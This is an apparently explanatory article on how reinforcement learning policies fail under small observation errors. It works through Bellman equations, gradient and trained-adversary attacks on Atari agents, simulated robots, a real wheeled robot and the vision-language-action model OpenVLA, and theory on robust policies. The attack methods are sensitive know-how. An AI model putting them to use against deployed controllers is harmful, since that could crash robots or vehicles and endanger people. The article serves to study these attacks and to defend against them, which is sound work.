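# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to errors in the observed state, and what Bellman consistency guarantees

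## What does a policy act on, and what does the Bellman equation require?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. That description usually comes from a sensor, a camera or a screen, and it can be wrong. Research on robustness to observation errors concerns how much reward a policy loses when the description is slightly wrong, whether because of ordinary noise or because someone chose the error to do damage. Much of the theory uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of acting in one situation to the value of the situations that follow.

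### A heater with two states

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

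Take a room with an electric heater. Once an hour a controller either heats or leaves the heater off. An hour that starts with the room warm is worth 2, an hour that starts with it cold is worth 0, and heating costs 1. If the controller heats, the room is warm an hour later. If it does not, a cold room stays cold, and a warm room has an even chance of staying warm or going cold. Let γ be 0.5. (Practical work tends to use something like 0.99, but halves are easier to do by hand.)

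The Q-function of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-function of optimal behaviour. In an ordinary Markov decision process one fixed, non-random policy is best from every state at once, a property that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, take as their starting point. Q* satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

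Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action may lead to. The equation must hold for every state and every action, including actions that no sensible policy would take.

For the heater that makes four equations. Write W for the better of the two Q-values in the warm room and C for the better one in the cold room:

- Q*(warm, off) = 2 + 0.5 × (W + C)/2
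- Q*(warm, heat) = 1 + 0.5 × W
- Q*(cold, heat) = −1 + 0.5 × W
- Q*(cold, off) = 0 + 0.5 × C

Suppose the best plan is to heat when cold and switch off when warm. Then W = 2 + 0.25(W + C) and C = −1 + 0.5W. Substituting the second into the first gives W = 1.75 + 0.375W, so W = 2.8 and C = 0.4. The remaining two entries are 2.4 for heating a warm room and 0.2 for leaving a cold one alone. Each is lower than the entry for the other action in the same state, so the assumed plan is the best one.

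A computer need not guess. It can start with zeros everywhere and apply the right-hand side of the equation again and again:

| Pass | warm, off | warm, heat | cold, heat | cold, off | Largest distance from Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Exact | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

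Each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, which is why the procedure always ends up at Q* and nowhere else.

The greedy policy for a Q-function takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The greedy policy for Q* is optimal. Recent work on physical control, such as *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), still derives its policies this way when it learns values. In the table, the greedy action in the cold room is wrong after one pass but right after three, when the values are still off by up to 0.2.

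How much inaccuracy a greedy policy can tolerate depends on the action gap, the difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions in a state. The gap is 0.4 in the warm room and 0.2 in the cold one. It is also the return lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally from then on. If every estimated Q-value is off by less than half the gap, the greedy action stays the same. When the gap is small, even a small error can change the action. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with an even chance of entering a bad state permanently, or abstain for a reward of 0. The rewards in the bad state are set so that abstaining is only slightly better, because Q* for eating is the value of eating once and abstaining from then on. An estimate that is off by that slight difference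 can produce a policy of eating cake every time, which is the worst policy available.

### Bellman error and value error

For a learned Q-function, the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation are rarely equal. Their difference at a given state and action is the Bellman error. Suppose that training has produced the exact heater table except for one entry, with 0.5 in place of 0.2 for leaving a cold room unheated. The right-hand side for that entry is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the Bellman error there is 0.25. The mistake also raises the right-hand side for switching off in a warm room to 2.825, because that action may lead to the cold state, and the Bellman error there is −0.025. The other two entries have no error. The greedy policy now never heats a cold room, so the room stays cold.

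The wrong entry was off by 0.3, though, and its Bellman error was 0.25. The difference between a learned value and the true one is the value error, which normally can't be measured because the true values are unknown. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well Bellman error serves as a proxy for value error. They used the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which uses the value of that policy's next action instead of the maximum over actions. The Bellman error is zero at every state and action exactly when the value error is. Otherwise, the two can differ widely because errors on the two sides of the equation can cancel. If every learned value is 1 too high, the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ is 0.99. By their bounds, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 at that discount factor is compatible with an average value error anywhere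 between about 0.5 and 100.

"Bellman consistency" means that the Bellman error is zero, or small, on a stated set or distribution of states and actions. The strength of the claim depends on that set or distribution and on what "small" means.

### Learning from samples

Most problems have too many states to store Q-values in a table. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaces the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). Its input is the last four screens of a video game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its output is an estimated Q-value for each action. After an initial period of more random play, the program takes a random action a tenth of the time and the greedy action otherwise. It stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that covers the last million frames. To train the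 network, it draws 32 stored transitions at random and uses the network's earlier weights to compute the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) for each. It then adjusts the current weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s,a) and that target.

This difference, the temporal-difference error, is a one-sample estimate of the Bellman error, and in a random environment the two can differ greatly. Suppose the heater's controller has the exact Q* and switches the heater off in a warm room. The target is 2 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 3.4 if the room stays warm and 2.2 if it cools. The true value is 2.8, so the temporal-difference error is +0.6 or −0.6 on every sample, while the Bellman error, which is the average of these, is zero.

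Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the policy, a network that gives each action a probability. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the program runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than a separate learned function had predicted for that state. It then makes several passes over the same data, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering the probability of the rest. Large steps on old data can make a policy much worse, so PPO clips the objective. With the usual setting of 0.2, if an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 does not increase the objective further.

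Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update, and the negative average came from a collapse on one task. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes PPO as limiting the update, before proposing a replacement for the clip. PPO does not minimise a Bellman error in Q, but its advantage estimates are sums of related terms of the form r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the learned prediction of a state's value.

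Both methods learn from the situations the agent encounters. The visitation distribution weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs, with later steps counting for less: d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t from 0. If the heater problem starts in the cold room and the agent follows the optimal policy, the weights are 0.6 for heating a cold room and 0.4 for switching off in a warm one. The other two pairs get zero weight, so an average Bellman error along this path would not reflect the table's values for them. Random exploration makes those weights slightly positive.

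Li and colleagues write DQN's training objective as the average absolute Bellman error under the current policy's visitation distribution. This is an idealisation, because DQN's replay memory mixes transitions from many earlier versions of the policy and its original loss squares the errors. But in both versions, state-action pairs that the agent rarely produces have little effect on the objective, which is what matters for robustness.

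### The room and the thermometer

So far the controller has known the state of the room, but a real controller has only a thermometer reading. The true state is the state the environment is in, the observation is what the policy receives, and the observation error is the difference between them. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from slightly wrong GPS coordinates. The route would be safe from where the car appears to be, but from its true position the car hits a wall. An observation error changes only the policy's input and leaves the environment the same. Other work on robust reinforcement learning addresses changes in the physics, such as a heavier robot arm.

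An observation can also be accurate but incomplete. Mnih and colleagues note that a single Atari screen does not reveal the full internal state of the game, which is one reason to give the network several frames. A policy needs memory to make up for this kind of missing information. False readings are a different problem, and for them the source of the error matters a great deal.

Suppose the controller heats whenever the thermometer reads below 19 °C, and the reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C. This limit is the perturbation radius, usually written ε. (DQN papers also use ε for the rate of random exploration, and PPO papers use it for the clipping range.) If the error is random, with every value in the range equally likely, then at a true temperature of 18.8 °C the reading reaches 19 °C about 30% of the time, and the heater still runs about seven hours out of ten. An adversary, in this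 sense, is a rule that picks, for each true state, an observation within the perturbation radius so as to lower the policy's return. Within the same limit, it can add the full 0.5 °C every hour, which keeps the heater off until the room drops below 18.5 °C.

Random observation noise with known probabilities fits an established model, the partially observable Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues point out that fixed observation probabilities cannot express a worst case, and they proposed the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to model it.

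A policy's natural return is the reward it earns with correct observations, and its attacked return is the reward it earns when an adversary alters them. In the two-state problem, the optimal policy has a natural return of 0.4 from the cold room and 2.8 from the warm one. If an adversary can swap "cold" and "warm" at every step, the attacked returns are 0 and 2. Every entry of Q* is still exact and the Bellman error is still zero everywhere, because the equation relates values at true states and has no term for the thermometer reading. Swapping the only two states is a large error. In a problem with many neighbouring states, the damage from a small error depends on whether the greedy action changes between the true state and the states near it.

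### Three ways to sum up an error

Training has to combine the errors at all states and actions into one number, such as their mean, their root mean square or their maximum. For five errors of sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean is 2, the root mean square is about 2.8 (the square root of 40/5 = 8), and the maximum is 6. For five errors of size 2, all three measures equal 2. The two lists have the same mean, but their maximums differ by a factor of three.

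These are, up to constant factors, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. On a continuous state space, an integral replaces the sum, possibly weighted by the visitation distribution. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but L2 is still a kind of average and, like L1, can be small despite a large isolated error. If one entry in a million has an error of 6 and the rest are exact, the mean error is 0.000006, the root mean square is 0.006, and the maximum is 6. The maximum is the relevant figure when an adversary can steer the policy's input towards that entry.

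"Measurement error" has two senses in this literature. Zhang and colleagues use it for errors from faulty sensors. In the title of Li and colleagues' paper, "infinity measurement error" means an L∞ norm, applied to the error in a Q-function or to the divergence between two policies. "Infinity" refers to the norm's subscript. Plainer names are "observation error" for a wrong reading and "worst-case error" for the largest value that an error takes over the states.

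## How can a small error in the observed state ruin a policy?

Researchers who attack video-game policies usually use a perturbation radius of 1/255, about one step on the 256-level brightness scale of a pixel. This error is far smaller than swapping "warm" and "cold", and a person watching the screen wouldn't notice it, but it can reduce a policy's reward to nothing. The error reverses the order of two Q-values, which changes the greedy action. The wrong action then leads to states where the policy gets less reward, and the adversary can interfere again at the next step.

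### Many tiny changes add up

The Atari DQN receives four screens, which contain 28,224 pixels in all. In this example, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the Q-function is linear for simplicity. Each action has a weight for every pixel, and its Q-value is the sum of the pixel values times their weights. For the current input, moving left has a Q-value of 10 and moving right has 9, so the action gap is 1. The two actions' weights differ by 0.01 at every pixel, and either action may have the larger weight.

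Changing one pixel by 1/255 moves the gap by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. But an adversary can brighten every pixel that favours "right" and darken every pixel that favours "left", each by 1/255. All 28,224 changes then move the gap in the same direction, by a total of 1.1 (ignoring pixels that are already fully black or white). This gives "right" the higher Q-value, so the policy goes right.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −1/255 and 1/255, the effects mostly cancel, and the gap typically moves by about 0.004. The adversary moves it about 290 times as far. This ratio is √(3n) for n equally weighted inputs, so it would be only about 3.5 for a policy with four inputs.

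Real networks are not linear. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the sensitivity of neural networks partly to nonlinear features that amplify small changes. In the linear example, small changes have a large effect even without this amplification because there are many inputs.

### From one wrong action to a lost episode

An error in the observed state can change a policy's action, and through it the states that follow and the accumulated return. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph, by contrast, does not affect the next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a robustness benchmark for continuous control, gives these later effects as the reason why attacks are more complex in reinforcement learning.

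The shortfall of an action is the optimal value of the state minus Q* for the action taken. If the shortfall at each step t along the attacked path is multiplied by γᵗ, the sum is, on average, exactly the difference between the optimal return and the attacked return. This follows from the Bellman equation, which makes the values of all the states in between cancel. In the heater problem, an adversary that makes a cold room look warm causes a shortfall of 0.2 every hour. With γ at 0.5, the sum 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 + … is 0.4, which is the whole return available from the cold room. With γ at 0.99, the same hourly shortfall would add up to 20.

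Shortfalls can also grow over time. For example, suppose a car earns 1 for every second it stays on the road. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying on the road forever is worth 10. The car can be in the middle of the road, one step out, or two steps out at the edge. Each second, it steers one step towards the middle (or stays there) or one step outward. A step outward from the edge takes it off the road permanently.

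In the middle of the road and one step out, Q* is 10 for both actions, because a car that steers away can still steer back. At the edge, steering away earns 1 and then nothing, which is 9 less than steering back. An adversary that reverses the steering three times in a row reduces the return from 10 to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Only the third error lowers the best return the car can still achieve, but it could not have taken the car off the road without the first two.

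An adversary therefore does not need to interfere constantly, because one error is enough if the car has already drifted to the edge. *ARB4WM* cites attacks that alter only selected frames and still degrade behaviour over the long run.

### How an attacker looks for the error

For a linear Q-function, the adversary does the most damage by adding ε × sign(w) to the state, where w lists the wrong action's weights minus the right action's. This raises an input by ε where the difference is positive and lowers it by ε where the difference is negative. Near any one state, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear function, with its gradient in place of w. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves each input by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign for that input.

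FGSM came from work on image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library, credits them with the first systematic demonstration that policies are vulnerable. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), they attacked DQN and two methods that train a policy directly, on four Atari games. FGSM needs a loss on probabilities, but DQN outputs Q-values, so they converted the Q-values to probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher Q-values higher probabilities. Some of their attacks worked without access to the network's parameters.

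The linear approximation gets worse with distance from the starting point, so a single large step can miss a damaging input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If the input has moved by more than ε, PGD moves it back to that limit.

FGSM and PGD are search methods, so the attacker must still choose an objective. In games with few actions, the usual objective is to minimize the probability of the network's preferred action. Li and colleagues test two attacks with this objective, a ten-step PGD attack and one called MinBest, which they trace to the 2017 paper. The attacker needs the network's parameters but no knowledge of the game. The attack counts as a success if the network chooses any action other than the one it originally preferred, even a harmless one.

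A robot's movements vary continuously, so there may be no second-best action to switch to. The maximal action difference attack (MAD) of Zhang and colleagues searches for the observation that most changes the policy's distribution over actions. For a typical PPO policy, this means maximising the squared distance between the intended action and the new one, with each component divided by its variance. The search needs some randomness to start, because the distance is at its minimum of zero at the true state, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. Like MinBest, MAD requires the policy's parameters and does not account for the consequences of the action.

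Critic-based attacks do take the consequences into account. Pattanaik and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, used a critic, which is a learned value function, to guide the search for a false observation ŝ. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker chooses ŝ to minimise Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the policy chooses when it sees ŝ. The original version evaluated Q at ŝ instead of s, and the attack worked better after Zhang and colleagues corrected this.

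The attacker now needs a good Q-function as well as the policy, but PPO's critic learns only V. Minimising V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, which may not lead the policy to choose a bad action.

Robust Sarsa, also by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this by training a new Q-function just for the attack. The attacker runs the finished policy, records its transitions and fits a Q-function to them by temporal-difference learning. A second term in the loss penalises Q-values that change sharply with a slight change in the action, because such jumps often do not reflect the action's true value and would send the search in a useless direction. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, their undefended PPO policy scored 4,620 without an attack, 4,589 under a critic-based attack, 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust Sarsa, so testing with only the first two attacks would have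 made the policy look robust.

### The strongest adversary has to plan

Each of these methods chooses an error for its effect on the current action, which is not enough against the car. In the middle of the road and one step out, the critic of the unattacked policy gives both actions a value of 10, so a critic-based attack does not favour errors that push the car outwards and may never get it to the edge.

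Finding the best plan against a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's state is the true state, its action is the observation it shows the policy, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. Because the policy is fixed, its reactions are simply part of the environment. The next true state then depends only on the current state and the observation shown, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues prove that the value of a fixed policy π under its strongest adversary satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

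V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r(s,a) + γV(s′)], where π chooses a after seeing ŝ

B(s) is the set of observations within the perturbation radius of s. As with the heater table, repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation converges to its only solution. The same deterministic adversary is the worst one for every starting state.

For the car, suppose that B(s) always contains an observation that makes the policy steer the wrong way. The value is then 1 at the edge, 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 one step out, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 in the middle. The equation therefore accounts for the danger at the edge even in the middle of the road, where the ordinary critic still gives 10 for either action.

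When there are only a few states, an attacker can solve the equation exactly. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot used as a standard test problem, has 111 numbers in its observation, so the attacker has to train an adversary and may not find the worst one. SA-RL, published in 2021, uses reinforcement learning to train a second agent that produces the observation errors directly. The attacker needs to run the policy many times and see the rewards, but does not need the policy's gradients.

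PA-AD, from 2022, trains an adversary to choose the direction in which to push the policy's action, then uses FGSM to find an observation error that pushes it that way. This makes the learning problem smaller, since an action usually has far fewer components than an observation, but the attacker again needs the policy's gradients.

### Scores of undefended agents

Li and colleagues ran these attacks on agents trained without any defence and averaged each return over 50 episodes. In Pong, where the return is the difference in points and ranges from −21 to 21, their DQN agent won 21–0 with correct observations and lost 21–0 under PGD with ε at 1/255. The same attack reduced its return from 33.9 to 0 in Freeway, from 1,317 to 22 in BankHeist and from 41,492 to 0 in RoadRunner. MinBest also reduced the return to −21 in Pong and to 0 in the other three games.

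For PPO, they used four simulated robots that have to move forward. The radii are larger than in the games and apply to rescaled observations. PPO's results vary a lot between training runs, so they trained 17 agents and reported the median performance.

| Attack on undefended PPO | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Halfcheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,622 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
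| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| Critic-based | 2,035 | 4,584 | 3,281 | 4,696 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust Sarsa | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

On Ant, random noise reduces the return by 1%. Errors within the same radius reduce it to 1,768 when the attacker maximises the change in the action, and to −3,107 when a trained adversary chooses them. (Returns can be negative because the robot loses reward for moving backwards.) A policy's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor guide to its worst case. This may be because, in the linear calculation with 111 equally weighted inputs, an adversary moves the output about 18 times as far as random noise typically does. That calculation covers a single step, and an adversary that plans also benefits as losses build up over an episode.

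The ranking of the attacks changes from robot to robot. MAD removes two thirds of the return on Ant but almost none on Walker2d. On Walker2d, even large changes in the action apparently do little harm unless the attacker picks the right ones. SA-RL is the strongest attack on Hopper and Halfcheetah, and PA-AD is the strongest on Ant and Walker2d. Agents trained with a defence keep much more of their return, though how much also depends on the attack.

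### Evidence from robots

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. A PPO-based policy, trained on the robot itself, controlled the throttle and steering. Its observation had 130 components, of which 128 were a neural network's compression of the camera image and two were the measured speed and turning rate.

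The attacker could not see the policy's parameters or query the policy. It used recordings of safe driving, supplemented by practice in a matching environment, to build three models: a substitute policy, a predictor of the next observation, and a model that scores how little an observation resembles safe driving. At each step, it used PGD to find an error that would make the substitute policy choose an action whose predicted next observation had a high score. It then added the same error to the real policy's observation.

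Under attack with ε at 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives of up to 300 steps, after a median of 93 steps. It never left the track in 5 drives with random noise of the same size, or in 20 drives without any error. With ε at 0.2 and access to the real policy's gradients, the attack succeeded in all 9 drives, while random noise succeeded in none of 9. A critic-based attack at 0.1 succeeded in 3 of 10 drives, because the critic was nearly flat within the radius and its gradient mainly reduced the throttle.

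There were few drives, but the contrast is large. The more serious limitation is that Fan and colleagues altered the 130 numbers directly, as an intruder in the robot's perception software might, and did not try to fool the camera. We cannot tell from the experiment whether someone could produce the same errors by changing what the camera sees.

In their simulations, random noise was not always harmless. On one driving task, uniform noise with ε at 0.1 raised the average number of safety violations per episode from 0.7 to 39. A noise test can therefore expose some fragile policies, even though passing it proves little. On another task, the attack aimed to cause violations rather than lower the return. It raised the average number of speeding steps per episode from 0.01 to 12, while the return fell only from 257 to 247, so someone monitoring only the return would have seen almost nothing wrong.

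Walking robots have similar weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found sequences of small disturbances that made state-of-the-art controllers for four-legged robots fail, in simulation and on a real robot.

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, one of the most studied, learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. Small errors can still change its actions, even though it has no Q-values whose ranking they could reverse, and the consequences build up over a task in the same way.

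*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports attacks on OpenVLA in simulation, with ε at 8/255 and 60 episodes per condition. One-step FGSM lowered the success rate by 35 percentage points for opening a drawer and by 5 for closing one, but raised it by 7 for moving one object near another. Ten-step PGD lowered the success rate on these three tasks by 45, 20 and 20 points respectively. On a fourth task, the model succeeded only 10% of the time without an attack, and both attacks raised its success rate by about 30 points, apparently by disrupting whatever was making it fail.

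The damage also grows with the radius. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), OpenVLA's success rate on one set of simulated tasks under PGD was 83% at 2/255, 67% at 4/255, 33% at 8/255 and 0% at 16/255. Each figure comes from only six episodes, so one episode changes the rate by 17 percentage points. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that an attack on the model's visual features reduced success to near zero on some task sets at 4/255.

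Some attacks use a printed patch placed in the scene, which is plainly visible and changes a few pixels by a lot. Optimised patches still do clearly more harm than random ones, though the gap is smaller than for less visible attacks. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), optimised patches made OpenVLA fail every time, while failure rates with random patches were 24 to 64 percentage points lower, depending on the task set.

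## Does a best policy against observation attacks always exist?

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy achieves the highest expected return from every starting state. When an adversary chooses the observations, there may be no such policy, because the one that performs best under attack from one state may do badly from another. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2020 for policies that react only to the current observation. Policies with memory can do much better, but the best one is hard to compute.

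### The state-adversarial decision process

The SA-MDP extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) of observations that the adversary may show in each true state s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one observation ν(s) from B(s). The policy π receives only ν(s) and draws its action from π(·|ν(s)). The reward and the next state depend on that action and on the true state s.

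A policy and an adversary together behave like a single ordinary policy, π∘ν, which in true state s does whatever π does on seeing ν(s). The attacked value of π is the lowest value that any adversary can force:

Ṽ_π(s) = min over ν of V_{π∘ν}(s)

An optimal robust policy π* is a single policy that satisfies Ṽ_π*(s) ≥ Ṽ_π(s) for every state s and every policy π. Here Ṽ_π(s) is the value of π from state s against the adversary that is worst for π.

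### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

For a fixed policy, the attacked value solves the Bellman equation that gave the car its value of 2.71, which takes the minimum over the observations in B(s). This equation has only one solution. Suppose two guesses at the attacked values differ by at most d in any state. For each observation the adversary could show, the two right-hand sides then differ by at most γd, and so do their minimums. Each pass multiplies the largest difference by at most γ (which makes it a contraction), so every initial guess converges to the same values. Choosing observations at random doesn't help the adversary, because the average of their values cannot be lower than the lowest one.

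*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to attackers who can also change the true state, the action or the reward. The attacker may have its own goal, such as making the agent imitate a chosen policy. In all these cases, the best attack on a fixed policy can be found by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

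### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues' counterexample has three states in a ring. At each step, the agent either stays where it is or moves to the next state (1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 to 1). It earns a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a total discounted reward of 100. The adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

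With correct observations, the best policy moves in state 1, stays in the other two, and earns 100 from every state. The adversary can reduce this to 0 by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so that it stays, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so that it moves. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that stays on some observations and moves on others, which covers six of the eight. The remaining two take the same action whatever the observation.

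| Policy | Attacked value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first four rows come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last follows from the same equations. Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin flip from at least one state, which cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process.

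A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, because always staying does. It would need a reward at every step, so it would have to stay whatever the adversary showed it. If it sometimes moved when shown state 1, the adversary could show it state 1 when it was in state 2. But always staying earns nothing from state 1, while the coin flip earns 50, so there is no optimal robust policy.

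Without an observation attack, a designer can change the policy's action in one state without affecting the others. When an adversary can alter observations, the action chosen for an observation applies in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation, and those states may need different actions.

Because of this conflict, the obvious Bellman equation for the best robust policy does not work either. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies an equation that uses, separately in each state, the policy with the best worst case there. The equation has exactly one solution, which in the ring is 100 in every state, because "always move" is the best choice for state 1 and "always stay" is the best choice for the other two. No single policy does both, so no policy achieves these values from all three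 states.

Han and colleagues prove that, when the states and actions are finite, some policy always achieves the weaker goal of maximising the attacked value averaged over a given distribution of starting states. The maximum exists because this average changes continuously with the policy's action probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also defines its goal as an expected return over starting states.

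The best policy then depends on where the agent starts. In the ring, the adversary can always show the same state, so a memoryless policy can do no better than one that moves with a fixed probability. If the agent always starts in state 1, the best probability of moving is about 0.1. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying is best and earns 66.7 on average, although it earns nothing from state 1.

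The counterexample works only if the adversary can make one state look like another that calls for the opposite action. Li and colleagues later assumed that the adversary can't do this, and under that assumption a best policy exists.

### A bound on the loss

Whether or not a best policy exists, Zhang and colleagues can limit what an attack costs a given policy. They measure how much its action probabilities change when the observation changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their bound is

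max over s of [V_π(s) − Ṽ_π(s)] ≤ α × max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

with α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × max|R|, where max|R| is the largest reward in absolute value.

If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, α is 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.005. For a PPO policy that samples its actions from a normal distribution, shifting the mean by 1.3% of the standard deviation is enough to exceed that limit. For a deterministic policy, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the bound on the loss is either 0 or 19,802.

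Part of this looseness comes from the method of proof. An attacked agent drifts away from the states it would otherwise have visited, and the proof adds up this drift as if it could grow forever. In fact it stops growing once the attacked and unattacked runs have nothing in common. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, correct the same overcount in a related result, which compares one policy in two slightly different environments. Their argument uses only the expected rewards and the probabilities of going from state to state, so it also covers one environment with and without an attack. If the distance is at most δ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

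1/(1−γ) − (1−δ)/(1−γ(1−δ))

| Largest change in action probabilities (δ), γ = 0.99 | Zhang and colleagues' bound | Bound from Lobel and Parr's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 198 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,980 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 19,802 | 100 |

The second bound still allows a large loss, and a better proof cannot lower it without further assumptions about the environment. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, with a small chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward forever. An attack that adds a 1% chance of that move removes about half the return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as a reason to improve the training objective instead of tightening the analysis. That reasoning is fair for very small changes, where the older simulation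 bound is nearly exact, but at δ = 0.01 the tighter analysis cuts Zhang and colleagues' figure by three quarters.

The bound limits only the loss relative to the natural return, which may itself be poor. The coin-flip policy loses nothing under attack because its action probabilities never change, but it earns only half of what is possible with correct observations. Training methods that penalise this distance therefore have to balance the penalty against reward.

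### What memory adds

So far the policy has seen only the current observation, but memory can help a great deal. In the heater example, if an adversary swaps "warm" and "cold" every hour and the controller knows it, the controller can reverse each reading and earn its full natural return. Han and colleagues note that any fixed one-to-one mapping from states to observations leaves an ordinary problem with the states relabelled.

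A disguise that makes several states look the same is harder to undo. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the SA-RL attack, proves that an agent facing a fixed, known adversary must solve a partially observable Markov decision process. The adversary's rule determines the observation probabilities. The best policy in such a process usually depends on the history of observations and actions.

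They demonstrate this in a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1, where the adversary can report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The optimal policy reaches the target when there is no attack, but repeatedly runs into a trap under the worst attack. This policy is an exact table, not a neural network, so the weakness lies in the policy itself. The 2021 team then kept that adversary fixed and solved the resulting problem. The new controller earned nearly the full reward with only eight internal memory states. However, it was the best response to one known adversary, and a different one might defeat it.

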